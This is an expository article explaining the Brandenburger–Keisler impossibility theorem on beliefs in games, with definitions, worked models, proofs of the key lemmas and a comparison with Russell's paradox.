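# The Brandenburger–Keisler Theorem: Why No Model Can Contain Every Assumption Two Players Might Make About Each Other

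## Belief models, and the difference between believing and assuming

The Brandenburger–Keisler theorem, a result in game theory, limits how many of two players' beliefs about each other, and about each other's beliefs, a single mathematical model can contain. The players are conventionally called Ann and Bob. Adam Brandenburger, a game theorist at New York University, and H. Jerome Keisler, a logician at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, published the theorem in 2006 in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*. They start from a sentence that cannot be true of any two players: "Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong". From it they derive that every model of a certain kind lacks some belief that the players' own language can describe.

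The word "assumes" has a technical meaning in that sentence, and the theorem depends on it.

### Why game theorists write down beliefs about beliefs

Classical game theory describes a game by its players, the strategies open to each, and the payoffs. Epistemic game theory adds a description of what the players know and believe, including their uncertainty about what the others will do and what the others are thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) traces the field to the 1980s.

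These two uncertainties are hard to separate. A rational player, in the usual sense, chooses the strategy that is best given her beliefs about the other player's choice. So to decide whether Ann is rational, the analyst must specify what she believes about Bob's strategy. To decide whether she believes that Bob is rational, the analyst must also specify what she believes he believes about her strategy, and so on through higher levels of belief.

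*The Power of Paradox* (Brandenburger, 2001) illustrates the point with a small game. Ann has two stacks of coins, worth $2 and $1. She can take the larger and leave Bob the smaller, or pass both to him. If she passes, an umpire raises the larger stack to $4. Bob can then take the $4 and leave Ann $1, or pass the stacks back. If he passes, the umpire raises the smaller stack to $3. Ann can then take the $4 or pass a final time. If she passes, the umpire raises the larger stack to $6, which Bob must take, leaving Ann $3.

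Suppose Ann passes on her first turn and plans to take the $4 on her second. That is rational if she is sure that Bob will pass. A rational Bob would pass if he thought Ann was as likely as not to pass again, since passing would then be worth ½ × $3 + ½ × $6 = $4.50 to him, more than the $4 he could take at once. Ann's first move therefore makes sense given what she believes Bob believes about her plan. Brandenburger describes the move as a bluff. It fails in his example because Bob is sure that Ann will take the money on her second turn, so he takes the $4 first. An analyst cannot tell from the rules or the payoffs which of these beliefs the players hold.

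Such beliefs never end when written out level by level. In 1967–68, John Harsanyi found a compact notation for them that game theorists still use. He gave each player a set of *types*, where a type fixes the player's beliefs about the other player's strategy and type together. Siniscalchi (2007), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, gives an example with two types per player and two possible choices, a and b. One type of player 1 is certain that player 2 will choose a and is of a type that gives even odds to player 1's two choices. That type of player 2 assigns probability ½ to player 1 being of the other type, which expects b with probability 0.7. A four-row table is enough to work out the players' beliefs at any depth.

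### Seeing, believing and assuming

Brandenburger and Keisler keep Harsanyi's idea and drop the probabilities. In their setting a player either rules a possibility out or does not.

A *belief model* has a non-empty set Uᵃ of states for Ann, a non-empty set Uᵇ of states for Bob, and two relations. The relation Pᵃ(x, y), read "x *sees* y", holds when Ann, in her state x, considers it possible that Bob is in his state y. The relation Pᵇ(y, x) does the same for Bob. Ann can be wrong about Bob, since she may see only states that he is not in. A model may contain further relations, for instance to describe what the players do or what they believe about themselves, but the theorem does not use them.

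The two relations must meet two conditions. First, every state sees at least one state of the other player. A state that saw none would, by the definition below, believe everything, including contradictions. Second, neither relation is total, which means that some state of Ann fails to see some state of Bob, and vice versa. This excludes trivial cases such as a model with one state for each player, each seeing the other. In that model each player could have only one belief, and would have it, so no impossibility theorem could hold.

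Now let Y be a set of Bob's states, for example all those in which he shows heads. The two central definitions are:

- x **believes** Y if {y : Pᵃ(x, y)} ⊆ Y, that is, every state that x sees lies in Y;
- x **assumes** Y if {y : Pᵃ(x, y)} = Y, that is, the states that x sees are exactly those in Y.

The same definitions apply to Bob with the roles exchanged. In each state, a player assumes exactly one set of the opponent's states, and believes that set and every set that contains it. Brandenburger and Keisler also call an assumption a strongest belief, because all the player's other beliefs about the opponent follow from it. Assuming is therefore more demanding than believing, though in ordinary speech it is, if anything, weaker. If Ann assumes that Bob shows heads, she is sure of heads and has no further opinion about him, because she considers possible every state in which he shows heads.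 If she is also sure that Bob expects tails from her, she believes that he shows heads but does not assume it, unless he expects tails in every state in which he shows heads.

A model with two states for each player shows the difference. Ann's states are x₁ and x₂, and Bob's are y₁ and y₂.

| State | Sees | Assumes | Believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ (Ann) | y₁ | {y₁} | {y₁} and {y₁, y₂} |
| x₂ (Ann) | y₁, y₂ | {y₁, y₂} | {y₁, y₂} |
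| y₁ (Bob) | x₁ | {x₁} | {x₁} and {x₁, x₂} |
| y₂ (Bob) | x₂ | {x₂} | {x₂} and {x₁, x₂} |

The state x₁ believes the set {y₁, y₂} but does not assume it, since x₁ rules out y₂. Every belief model has a similar case. Because Pᵃ is not total, at least one of Ann's states rules out some state of Bob's, and so believes Uᵇ without assuming it.

Brandenburger and Keisler say that a model has a *hole* at a non-empty set if no state of the other player assumes that set, and a *big hole* if no state of the other player even believes it. In the table, {x₁, x₂} is a hole because neither of Bob's states sees both of Ann's, but it is not a big hole because both of his states believe it. The set {y₂} is a big hole because both of Ann's states see y₁, so neither can believe that Bob is in y₂. A model has a big hole at a set exactly when it has a hole at every non-empty subset of that set.

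In applications to games, a state has two components, a strategy and a type. The type alone determines what the state sees, so two states with the same type and different strategies hold the same beliefs. Brandenburger and Keisler illustrate this with Matching Pennies, in which two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match and the other wins if they differ. Ann's strategies are U and D, and her types are vᵃ and wᵃ. Bob's strategies are L and R, and his types are vᵇ and wᵇ. Type vᵃ assumes the single pair (L, vᵇ), so Ann of this type is sure that Bob plays L and that his type is vᵇ. Type wᵇ of Bob assumes the single pair (U, vᵃ).

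When Ann plays U with type vᵃ and Bob plays R with type wᵇ, Ann is wrong about Bob's strategy and type. Bob is right about Ann's strategy and type, and because he is right about her type, he is also right that she expects him to play L. Bob sees only one state of Ann, and that state does not see him. A model containing such a state is not defective, because a belief model is meant to describe what players might think, including their errors.

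The Matching Pennies model still has many holes. Bob has four states (two strategies times two types), which form fifteen non-empty sets. Ann has two types, so she has at most two different assumptions, and at least thirteen of the fifteen sets are holes.

### Languages and complete models

Whether a hole is a loss depends on whether the players could have framed the missing belief. Brandenburger and Keisler therefore give the players a *language*. Its statements come from first-order logic, the standard formal language of mathematics, and are built from the relations of the model with "and", "or", "not", "if", "for every" and "there is". A statement about Bob *defines* the set of his states at which it is true. Any collection of such statements counts as a language, so the analyst can choose how much the players can express.

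A belief model is *complete* for a language if some state of Ann assumes each non-empty set of Bob's states that the language defines, and some state of Bob assumes each such set of Ann's. Such a model has no holes at these sets. The definition leaves out the empty set because every state sees at least one of the other player's states. Logicians also use "complete" for an unrelated property of proof systems and theories. Brandenburger and Keisler concede that "assumption-complete" would describe their notion better, and Abramsky and Zvesper (2010) use that term in *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler*.

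The two-state model above is complete for some languages and incomplete for others. Let the language contain four statements:

- "Ann rules out nothing", which defines {x₂};
- "Ann rules out something", which defines {x₁};
- "every state of Ann sees Bob", which defines {y₁};
- "Bob is in some state or other", which defines {y₁, y₂}.

For each of these sets, the table has a state that assumes it, so the model is complete for this language. If we add the statement "some state of Ann does not see Bob" to the language, the same model is no longer complete, because the statement defines {y₂} and the model has a big hole there.

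With a rich enough language, counting alone shows that completeness is impossible, because Georg Cantor proved that every set has more subsets than elements. Suppose a function f pairs each element s of a set S with a subset f(s) of S. Let D, the *diagonal* set, contain every element s that does not belong to f(s). If D were equal to f(d) for some element d, then d would belong to D exactly when it did not belong to D, which is a contradiction. So f pairs no element with D, whether S is finite or infinite.

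Brandenburger showed in a 2003 paper that no belief model is complete for a language that defines every set of states, and he and Keisler repeat the argument as a warm-up. One of the players, say Ann, has no more states than the other, Bob. Bob has at least two states, because the relations are not total. By Cantor's theorem, the set of Bob's states then has more non-empty subsets than members, and therefore more than Ann has states. Ann assumes only one set in each of her states, so at least one non-empty set of Bob's states is a hole, meaning that she never assumes it.

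This is a weak limit, since hardly any language is so rich. A language with a finite or countable vocabulary has only countably many statements, so it defines at most countably many sets, while an infinite set of states has uncountably many subsets. Brandenburger and Keisler show that a complete model can then be easy to build. They take infinitely many states for each player and a countable language that describes the states by features other than what they see, such as the strategies they contain. They then assign each non-empty definable set of Bob's states to some state of Ann, let that state see exactly the members of the set, and do the same for Bob. The resulting model is complete for the language because the definable sets are already fixed when the analyst decides which state sees which. If the language can also describe what states see, every such decision may change the sets that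 its statements define, and the construction no longer works.

Bertrand Russell's paradox concerns the set R of all sets that are not members of themselves. If R is a member of itself, it fails the condition for membership, so it is not a member. If R is not a member of itself, it meets the condition, so it is a member. Hence there is no such set. Abramsky and Zvesper state the same argument as a theorem about any universe of sets. The property "is not a member of itself" is definable over the universe, yet no set in the universe has as its members exactly the sets with that property. The argument uses the same step as Cantor's, with each set paired with the collection of its own members. Unlike a counting argument, however, it does not depend on the size of the universe, and it describes the missing set in one line. Brandenburger and Keisler's theorem is also a result of this kind, since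 it shows that no belief model, however large, is complete for its own first-order language.

### How the theorem came about

Brandenburger and Keisler presented the work at game theory meetings in Bologna in June 1999 and Stony Brook that July. Brandenburger's *The Power of Paradox*, a survey whose first version dates from June 2001, cites the theorem as a 1999 paper. The survey's informal version of the paradox uses "believes" throughout, whereas the final version uses "assumes" at one crucial place. Brandenburger and Keisler presented the work again to the Association for Symbolic Logic in 2004, and the full paper appeared in the logic journal *Studia Logica* in 2006. It also opens the 2014 collection *The Language of Game Theory*.

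The notion of assuming is older than the theorem. It comes from modal logic, the logic of expressions such as "necessarily" and "believes", and Humberstone (1987) studied it in *The modal logic of 'all and only'*, a paper that was not about games. In modal logic, a statement is necessary at a world if it is true at all the worlds accessible from there. Believing is defined the same way, with "sees" in place of accessibility. If we also require that the statement be true *only* at accessible worlds, then the accessible worlds are exactly those at which it is true, which is the definition of assuming. Humberstone's axioms for this combination are much more complicated than one might expect. Brandenburger and Keisler credit the logician Eric Pacuit with drawing their attention to the precedent.

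## The impossibility theorem, step by step

### The paradox in words

Suppose Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong. If C stands for "Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong", then Ann believes that Bob assumes C. Brandenburger and Keisler derive a contradiction by asking whether C is true.

Suppose C is true. Ann then believes that Bob's assumption is wrong, and since she is aware of her own beliefs, she believes that C is true. But she also believes that Bob assumes C, so she believes that his assumption is right. If her beliefs are consistent, she cannot believe both, so C is false.

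Now suppose that C is false. Then Ann does not believe that Bob's assumption is wrong, and since she is aware of this too, she believes that C is false. But she thinks Bob assumes C, so she believes that his assumption is wrong, which means that C is true.

Both cases depend on Ann knowing what she believes and what she does not believe, which logicians call positive and negative introspection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the introspection step explicitly in the first case. In the second, it goes from Ann's not believing that the assumption is wrong to her believing that it is correct, which does not follow if she is undecided. Negative introspection closes that gap, but a theorem that needed it would apply only to people with perfect insight into their own minds. The formal proof avoids this requirement by using only what each player believes about the other.

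The word "assumes" matters even in the informal argument. Suppose Bob merely believed C, and also believed that Ann will show tails. Ann could then consistently think that he is right about C but wrong about tails, so the first case would produce no contradiction. But if C is Bob's strongest belief about Ann, everything else he believes about her follows from C, so he cannot be right about C and wrong about the rest. Brandenburger and Keisler explain that the sentence must concern one particular belief of Bob's but all of Ann's beliefs.

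A model that contained every belief the two players might have would contain this combination, so apparently there is no such model. To make a theorem of this, one has to say which beliefs "every" covers, and replace the word "wrong" with a condition on which states see which. (With that replacement the paradox stops resembling the Liar, "this sentence is false", and starts resembling Russell's.)

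### Why counting is not enough

In Proposition 5.1, Brandenburger and Keisler use Cantor's theorem to prove that no model is complete for a language that defines every set of states. They note that the same counting argument covers somewhat less expressive languages that still define more non-empty sets of Bob's states than Ann has states.

The counting argument does not rule out complete infinite models with a countable vocabulary, because Ann then has at least as many states as there are definable sets. By the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, every infinite structure with a countable vocabulary has a countable part in which the same first-order statements are true of the same elements. Brandenburger and Keisler use this to show, for the kind of belief model that occurs in games, that every complete model with a countable vocabulary contains a countable complete model. So if complete models for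 a first-order language are impossible, they must already be impossible in the countable case, where counting cannot rule them out because there are as many states as definable sets.

Even when a counting argument proves that a set is missing from the model, that set may be one that neither player could describe. To prove that the model lacks an assumption the players can express, one has to state such an assumption in their language.

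### The diagonal formula

The statement that does this is the *diagonal formula*, D(x):

∀y[Pᵃ(x, y) → ¬Pᵇ(y, x)]

The formula means that for every state y of Bob, if x sees y, then y does not see x. We can also treat D as the set of Ann's states at which the formula is true.

Brandenburger and Keisler offer D as the formal counterpart of "Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong". Suppose Bob is in state y. He assumes that Ann is in one of the states that y sees. If Ann is in state x, his assumption is right if y sees x and wrong otherwise. So if x sees only states that do not see x, Ann considers possible only states of Bob in which he is wrong about her.

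D does not have the form "x believes φ(y)" for any fixed statement φ about Bob, although it resembles a belief of Ann's. The condition "y does not see x" mentions x, so the set of Bob's states that satisfy it depends on x. For each state x of Ann, the formula checks whether the states of Bob that x sees also see x. Cantor's diagonal set has the same structure, since its definition checks whether each element belongs to the set paired with that element.

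The formula also shows how the formal argument avoids introspection. Ann need not have any belief about being in state x. The formula includes x because it is the state she is in, and the analyst compares it with what Bob sees.

A small model illustrates D. Let Ann's states x₁ and x₂ both see only y₁, and let Bob's state y₁ see only x₁ and his state y₂ see only x₂. State x₁ sees y₁ and y₁ sees x₁, so x₁ is not in D. State x₂ sees only y₁, which does not see x₂, so x₂ is in D and D = {x₂}. Bob's state y₂ sees exactly x₂, so y₂ assumes D. But neither of Ann's states sees y₂, so Ann never believes that Bob assumes D.

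### Why Ann cannot believe that Bob assumes D

The result from that model holds in every belief model. Brandenburger and Keisler's Lemma 5.6, the formal version of the verbal paradox, shows that Ann has no state in which she believes that Bob assumes D.

For the proof, suppose some state x₀ of Ann does believe it. Then every state of Bob that x₀ sees assumes D, which means it sees all the members of D and nothing else. Either x₀ is in D or it is not.

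Suppose x₀ is in D. Every state sees at least one state of the other player, so x₀ sees some state y₀. Since x₀ is in D, y₀ does not see x₀. But y₀ assumes D, so it sees every member of D, including x₀, which is a contradiction.

If x₀ is not in D, then by the definition of D some state y₀ that x₀ sees also sees x₀. But y₀ assumes D, so it sees only members of D. Hence x₀ is in D, again a contradiction.

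The two cases use different halves of the definition of assuming. The case where x₀ is in D uses the fact that y₀ sees *all* of D, while the case where x₀ is outside D uses the fact that y₀ sees *only* members of D, which is what believing D means. So if we weaken "Bob assumes D" to "Bob believes D", we still get a contradiction in the second case but not in the first, because y₀ may see some members of D without seeing x₀. Ann can therefore believe that Bob believes D, provided that she is in D.

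Abramsky and Zvesper isolate the core of the proof in a lemma that applies to any set p of Ann's states and does not mention D. Suppose that x₀ sees at least one state of Bob, and that every state it sees assumes p. Then x₀ belongs to p exactly when x₀ sees some state that sees it back. If x₀ is in p, every state x₀ sees also sees x₀, because that state sees all of p. Conversely, if x₀ sees a state that sees it back, x₀ is in p, because that state sees nothing outside p.

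"x₀ sees some state that sees it back" means that x₀ is not in D. So whenever Ann believes that Bob assumes p, her own state is in exactly one of p and D. For most choices of p this is a mild constraint, but for p = D it is impossible to satisfy. If p is the complement of D, every state satisfies it automatically. In the small model above, x₁ and x₂ both see only y₁, which assumes {x₁}, the complement of D. There Ann believes that Bob assumes that she does *not* believe his assumption to be wrong, and no paradox arises.

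Abramsky and Zvesper also extended the result to more players. *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Yamada 2026) restates their version with a proof that splits into the same two cases, using a single set of states instead of a separate set for each player. With a third player, Carol, D becomes the set of states w such that if Ann at w considers a state v possible, and Bob at v considers a state u possible, then Carol at u rules out w. No state exists at which Ann believes that Bob believes that Carol assumes D. Each further player adds one "believes" to the chain, and only the last player has to assume anything. As in the two-player case, the proof requires only that every player always considers something possible.

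### Why D is true somewhere

Lemma 5.6 alone does not show that a belief is missing, because D could be empty. In that case no state of Bob assumes D, and completeness does not require one to. The statement "Bob assumes D" is then false at every state, so completeness does not require Ann to believe it either.

D is in fact empty in many models. In any model where each of Ann's states sees a state that sees it back, Ann is never sure that Bob is wrong about her. So Brandenburger and Keisler need a second lemma, which shows that a model with enough other beliefs in it must also contain a state in D. They build those beliefs up from a simple statement about Bob:

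- (i) "Bob rules out nothing", true at y when y sees every state of Ann;
- (ii) "Ann believes that Bob rules out nothing", true at x when every state that x sees satisfies (i);
- (iii) "Bob believes that Ann believes that Bob rules out nothing", true at y when every state that y sees satisfies (ii).

By Lemma 5.5, if some state x₁ of Ann sees every state of Bob, and a state x₂ of Ann believes (iii), then x₂ is in D.

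Suppose that x₂ is not in D. Then x₂ sees some state y₂ that sees it back. The rest of the proof passes back and forth between these two states:

1. Since x₂ believes (iii) and sees y₂, statement (iii) is true at y₂. So y₂ believes (ii).
2. Since y₂ sees x₂, statement (ii) is true at x₂. So x₂ believes (i).
3. Since x₂ sees y₂, statement (i) is true at y₂. So y₂ sees every state of Ann.
4. By step 1, y₂ believes (ii), and by step 3 it sees all of Ann's states. So (ii) is true at all of them, including x₁, and x₁ believes (i).
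5. Since x₁ sees every state of Bob, (i) is true at every one of them. So every state of Bob sees every state of Ann.

This cannot happen in a belief model, because by definition some state of Bob does not see some state of Ann. So x₂ is in D.

Statement (i) works because it cannot be true of Bob in all his states, and because anything believed by a player who rules out nothing must be true in every state of the other player. The proof uses this second fact twice, for y₂ in step 4 and for x₁ in step 5. If x₂ and y₂ saw each other, a belief that Bob sometimes rules out nothing would imply that he never rules out anything.

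### Where the missing beliefs are

Brandenburger and Keisler use the two lemmas to prove that every belief model has a hole (a set never assumed) or a big hole (a set never even believed) in at least one of seven places (Theorem 5.7).

| Statement | In symbols | Missing belief |
|---|---|---|
| Ann is in some state or other | Uᵃ | Bob never assumes it |
| Bob is in some state or other | Uᵇ | Ann never assumes it |
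| (i) Bob rules out nothing | ∀x Pᵇ(y, x) | Ann never believes it |
| (ii) Ann believes that Bob rules out nothing | x believes ∀x Pᵇ(y, x) | Bob never believes it |
| (iii) Bob believes that Ann believes that Bob rules out nothing | y believes [x believes ∀x Pᵇ(y, x)] | Ann never believes it |
| (iv) Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong | D(x), that is, ∀y[Pᵃ(x, y) → ¬Pᵇ(y, x)] | Bob never assumes it |
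| (v) Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong | y assumes D(x) | Ann never believes it |

The proof goes down the table. Suppose that a model has none of these holes.

There is no hole at Uᵃ, so some state y₁ of Bob sees every state of Ann, and (i) is true at y₁. There is no hole at Uᵇ, so some state x₁ of Ann sees every state of Bob. Because (i) is true somewhere and there is no big hole at it, some state of Ann believes (i), which makes (ii) true there. For the same reason, some state of Bob believes (ii), which makes (iii) true there, and some state x₄ of Ann believes (iii). By Lemma 5.5, x₄ is in D, so D is not empty. There is no hole at D either, so some state of Bob assumes D, which makes (v) true. But by Lemma 5.6 no state of Ann believes (v), so there is a big hole at (v) after all.

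The main result, Theorem 5.4, follows at once: no belief model is complete for its own first-order language. Each of the statements in the table is a first-order statement about the relations Pᵃ and Pᵇ, which every belief model has. Written out in full, even (v) needs only those two relations and two variables:

∀x(Pᵇ(y, x) ↔ ∀y[Pᵃ(x, y) → ¬Pᵇ(y, x)])

So the theorem does not require a rich language. Every model, finite or infinite, has a hole in any language that contains the statements in the table. Adding relations to the model, for example to describe strategies or the players' beliefs about themselves, does not remove the holes, because the original statements are still in the language.

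The proof uses only two of the four conditions that the definition of a belief model places on the two relations. Lemma 5.6 requires every state of Ann to see something, and Lemma 5.5 requires that Bob's relation not be total. But the definition is symmetric in the two players, so exchanging Ann and Bob in the proof gives a second table, in which Bob cannot believe that Ann assumes his diagonal statement. Every belief model has a hole in both tables, though a single hole at Uᵃ or Uᵇ is enough for both.

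Some holes in the table are ordinary. A hole at Uᵃ means that Bob, in each of his states, rules out at least one of Ann's. Most small models used in examples have such holes, and an analyst could fill them by adding a state in which Bob considers all of Ann's states possible. The theorem matters because an analyst who fills the ordinary holes still ends up with one at (iv) or (v).

### A model patched hole by hole

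The following model, constructed here for illustration, shows what happens when we try to supply the missing beliefs. It starts with two states for Ann, x₁ and x₂, and two for Bob, y₁ and y₂. State x₁ always sees all of Bob's states and y₁ always sees all of Ann's, including those added later, so there is never a hole at Uᵃ or Uᵇ. State x₂ sees only y₁, and y₂ sees only x₁. At each later step, we try to supply the belief that was missing at the step before.

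| Step | Change | D | Hole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start with x₁, x₂, y₁, y₂ | empty | Bob never believes {x₂}, statement (ii) |
| 2 | Add y₃, which sees only x₂ | empty | Ann never believes {y₃}, statement (iii) |
| 3 | Add x₃, which sees only y₃ | {x₃} | Bob never assumes {x₃}, statement (iv) |
| 4 | Add y₄, which sees only x₃ | {x₃} | Ann never believes {y₄}, statement (v) |
| 5 | Add x₄, which sees only y₄ | {x₃, x₄} | Bob never assumes {x₃, x₄}, statement (iv) |
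| 6 | Let y₄ see x₄ as well | {x₃} | Bob never assumes {x₃}, statement (iv) |

The model has other holes, such as the one at {y₂} in step 1, but the table lists only the one the theorem predicts.

The following facts hold throughout. The state y₁ is the only state of Bob that sees all of Ann's states, so (i) defines {y₁}. The state x₂ assumes {y₁}, so there is no hole at {y₁}. Since x₂ is the only state of Ann that sees nothing but y₁, (ii) defines {x₂}. Both x₁ and x₂ see y₁, and y₁ sees both of them, so neither is ever in D.

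In step 1, Bob's state y₁ sees both of Ann's states, and his state y₂ sees only x₁. Neither believes {x₂}, the set of states in which Ann believes that Bob rules out nothing, so the model has a big hole at "Ann believes that Bob rules out nothing".

In step 2, y₃ assumes {x₂} and so fills that hole. It is also Bob's only state that believes {x₂}, so (iii) now defines {y₃}. But x₁ sees y₁, y₂ and y₃, and x₂ sees only y₁, so neither believes {y₃}.

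In step 3, x₃ assumes {y₃}, so x₃ believes (iii), and by Lemma 5.5 x₃ must be in D. We can check this directly, since x₃ sees only y₃, and y₃ does not see x₃. No other state is in D, so D = {x₃}. Bob's state y₁ sees all of Ann's states, y₂ sees only x₁, and y₃ sees only x₂, so none of them assumes D.

In step 4 we give Bob the missing assumption by adding a state y₄ that sees only x₃. This does not change D, since x₃ still sees only y₃. So y₄ is the only state that assumes D, and (v) defines {y₄}. Of Ann's states, x₁ sees all four of Bob's, x₂ sees y₁, and x₃ sees y₃. None believes {y₄}, so the hole is now at {y₄}, the last place on the list.

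Step 5 tries to repair this by adding x₄, a state of Ann that sees only y₄. At x₄, Ann believes that Bob is in y₄. But y₄ sees only x₃, not x₄, so x₄ belongs to D. Adding x₄ therefore enlarges D to {x₃, x₄}. Since y₄ sees only x₃, it still believes D but no longer assumes it, and no other state of Bob assumes D either.

In Step 6, we try to restore the assumption by letting y₄ see x₄ too. Then x₄ sees a state that sees it back, so x₄ drops out of D, leaving D = {x₃}. Since y₄ sees x₄, which is no longer in D, y₄ does not even believe D. So y₄ fails to assume D whether or not it sees x₄, as Lemma 5.6 requires.

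We could leave y₄ as it was in step 5 and add a new state y₅ that sees exactly x₃ and x₄. It assumes D, so the hole moves to {y₅}. A state x₅ that sees only y₅ would fill that hole, but x₅ would then be in D, and we would need a y₆ that sees x₃, x₄ and x₅. Repeating this forever does not produce a complete model either. In the resulting infinite model, D contains x₃ and all of Ann's later states. Each of Bob's states except y₁ sees only finitely many states, and y₁ sees x₁ and x₂, which are not in D, so none of Bob's states assumes D. If we added one that did, Ann would again have no state that believes Bob is in it.

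### Why the list cannot end earlier

At step 4, the patched model's only hole from the theorem's list is at (v), so that last entry is necessary. Brandenburger and Keisler show this with a stronger case, their Example 9.7, in which Bob can also assume every non-empty set of Ann's states, definable or not.

They build the example for any choice of strategies. With one strategy for each player and three types for Ann, the example is the model of step 4 with three more states for Bob, which see {x₁, x₂}, {x₁, x₃} and {x₂, x₃}. Bob has seven states, one for each non-empty set of Ann's three. The added states don't change the statements on the list. The state y₁ is still the only one that sees all of Ann's states, y₃ the only one that believes {x₂}, and y₄ the only one that assumes D = {x₃}. Ann's states assume exactly the three sets that the table requires of her before the last row: all of Bob's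 states, {y₁} and {y₃}. The last row requires her to believe {y₄}, and none of her states does.

A counting argument also shows that this model has holes, since Ann assumes only three of the 127 non-empty sets of Bob's states. But Brandenburger and Keisler show that the example also has a countable version, at least when the players have finitely or countably many strategies. In that version, Bob assumes every non-empty set of Ann's states definable in the first-order language. Ann has no hole at the earlier statements on the list, but she still has no state in which she believes that Bob assumes D.

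## In what sense it is a two-person Russell paradox

Brandenburger and Keisler describe the verbal version of their result, in which Ann believes that Bob's assumption is "wrong", as a multi-player counterpart of the Liar paradox, and the formal version as a multi-player counterpart of Russell's paradox. How one can respond to the contradiction depends on which comparison applies.

The Liar, "this sentence is false", is grammatical but seems to have no consistent truth value, and people usually blame the word "false". Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that a formal language rich enough to describe its own sentences cannot define which of them are true, so no one can write the Liar in such a language. The verbal argument about Ann and Bob calls a belief of Bob's wrong, and a critic could similarly reply that the players' language has no word for "wrong", so a model need not contain the belief.

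The formal version replaces "wrong" with "does not see" in the diagonal formula, and seeing is one of the relations that make up the model. When Brandenburger and Keisler retell their proof in plain English, the diagonal formula reads "Ann believes that Bob cannot see Ann". A critic can still object to the language, but would now have to deny the players a first-order statement about who considers what possible. Some languages do exclude it. For example, Yamada points out that the usual language of modal logic cannot express D because it has no means of comparing a state with itself.

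The phrase "Bob's assumption" also has a different role in each version. In the verbal argument, it only has to single out one of Bob's beliefs. Holliday and Pacuit (2016), in *Beliefs, Propositions, and Definite Descriptions*, observe that "the strangest proposition that Bob believes" would serve as well. The formal proof depends on an assumption being an exact set.

D also differs from the Liar sentence, which we cannot consistently call true or false. In a belief model, D is true at some of Ann's states and false at the others. The Brandenburger–Keisler contradiction refutes only the supposition that Ann has a certain further state, just as Russell's refutes the supposition that a certain set exists.

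### A single relation on Ann's states

Russell's argument works for any relation R on any collection X. Let ρ be the set of every x in X that does not bear R to itself. Then no c in X bears R to exactly the members of ρ, because c would bear R to itself if and only if it did not. In the original paradox, X is a universe of sets, and "c bears R to x" means that x is a member of c.

Ann's relation does not have this form. It leads from her states to Bob's, so the question whether one of her states sees itself does not arise. To get a relation on Ann's states alone, we have to go by way of Bob and come back. Say that x *reaches* x′ if x sees some state of Bob that sees x′:

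R(x, x′) ⟺ ∃y[Pᵃ(x, y) ∧ Pᵇ(y, x′)]

The relation R holds from x to x′ when Ann, in state x, considers it possible that Bob considers it possible that she is in state x′. R is the composition of the two players' relations, just as "is a grandparent of" is the composition of "is a parent of" with itself. Abramsky and Zvesper use R to reduce the two-person argument to a one-person one.

A state reaches itself when it sees some state of Bob that sees it back. The diagonal formula D is true at exactly the states that do not reach themselves, so it defines Russell's set ρ for the relation "reaches".

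| | Russell | Brandenburger and Keisler |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | A universe of sets | Ann's states |
| c bears R to x | x is a member of c | c sees some state of Bob that sees x |
| Diagonal set | The sets that are not members of themselves | D, the states that see no state that sees them back |
| What cannot exist | A set with exactly these members | A state at which Ann believes that Bob assumes D |

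The last row needs an argument because Russell's reasoning rules out only a state that reaches exactly the members of D. Suppose that Ann, in state x₀, believes that Bob assumes some set p. Then every state x₀ sees must see exactly the members of p. Since x₀ sees at least one state, it reaches exactly the members of p, which Russell's reasoning rules out when p = D.

The composite relation also shows why, in the model patched hole by hole, each repair led to a new hole. At step 5, Ann has four states. State x₁ sees all of Bob's states, and x₂ sees y₁, which sees all of Ann's. State x₃ sees only y₃, which sees x₂, and x₄ sees only y₄, which sees x₃. The table lists the states that each of Ann's states reaches, with D in the last row.

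| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ reaches | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| x₂ reaches | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| x₃ reaches | no | yes | no | no |
| x₄ reaches | no | no | yes | no |
| Belongs to D | no | no | yes | yes |

The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, is yes, yes, no, no. The row for D reverses each of these entries, so it differs from each state's row in that state's own column. We added x₄ to reach exactly the members of D, and its row matches D's in the first three columns. But adding x₄ also added a fourth column, where the two rows differ. If we let y₄ see x₄, as in step 6, the last entry in the row for x₄ becomes "yes", and the last entry in the row for D becomes "no".

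Put this way, the impossibility covers slightly more than the sentence about Ann and Bob. No state of Ann can reach exactly D. So the states of Bob that Ann considers possible cannot all believe D and together consider every state in D possible, even if none of them assumes D.

### The fixpoint lemma

The proof's core lemma, which Abramsky and Zvesper call the Basic Lemma, now takes one line. If Ann at x₀ believes that Bob assumes p, then x₀ reaches exactly the members of p, so x₀ reaches itself if and only if x₀ is a member of p.

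Abramsky and Zvesper use the lemma to restate the impossibility as a positive result. They consider operations O, such as negation, that turn a statement into another whose truth value depends only on that of the first. A *fixed point* of O is a statement S equivalent to O(S). By their fixpoint lemma, every definable operation O has a fixed point in any model where, for every definable set p, Ann has a state that sees something and believes that Bob assumes p.

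To prove it, let q(x) be the statement "x reaches itself", and let p(x) be O(q(x)). By hypothesis Ann has a state x₀ that believes that Bob assumes this p. The Basic Lemma gives

O(q(x₀)) ⟺ p(x₀) ⟺ q(x₀),

where the first equivalence is the definition of p. So q(x₀) is a fixed point of O. The definition of p does not mention x₀, and it must not, because we pick x₀ to suit p.

There are only four operations on two truth values: leaving the value alone, making it always true, making it always false, and reversing it. Only reversal has no fixed point, so the lemma's conclusion causes no contradiction for the other three. For example, if O makes every statement true, then p contains all of Ann's states, x₀ believes that Bob rules out nothing, and the lemma correctly implies that x₀ reaches itself. If O is negation, p is "x does not reach itself", which is D, and the lemma would make q(x₀) equivalent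 to its own negation. So the hypothesis fails for D, and Ann has no state at which she believes that Bob assumes D.

This version also shows how little logic the argument needs. Abramsky and Zvesper list three assumptions about x₀:

- if x₀ sees y and y sees x, then p is true at x;
- if x₀ sees y and p is true at x, then y sees x;
- x₀ sees some y.

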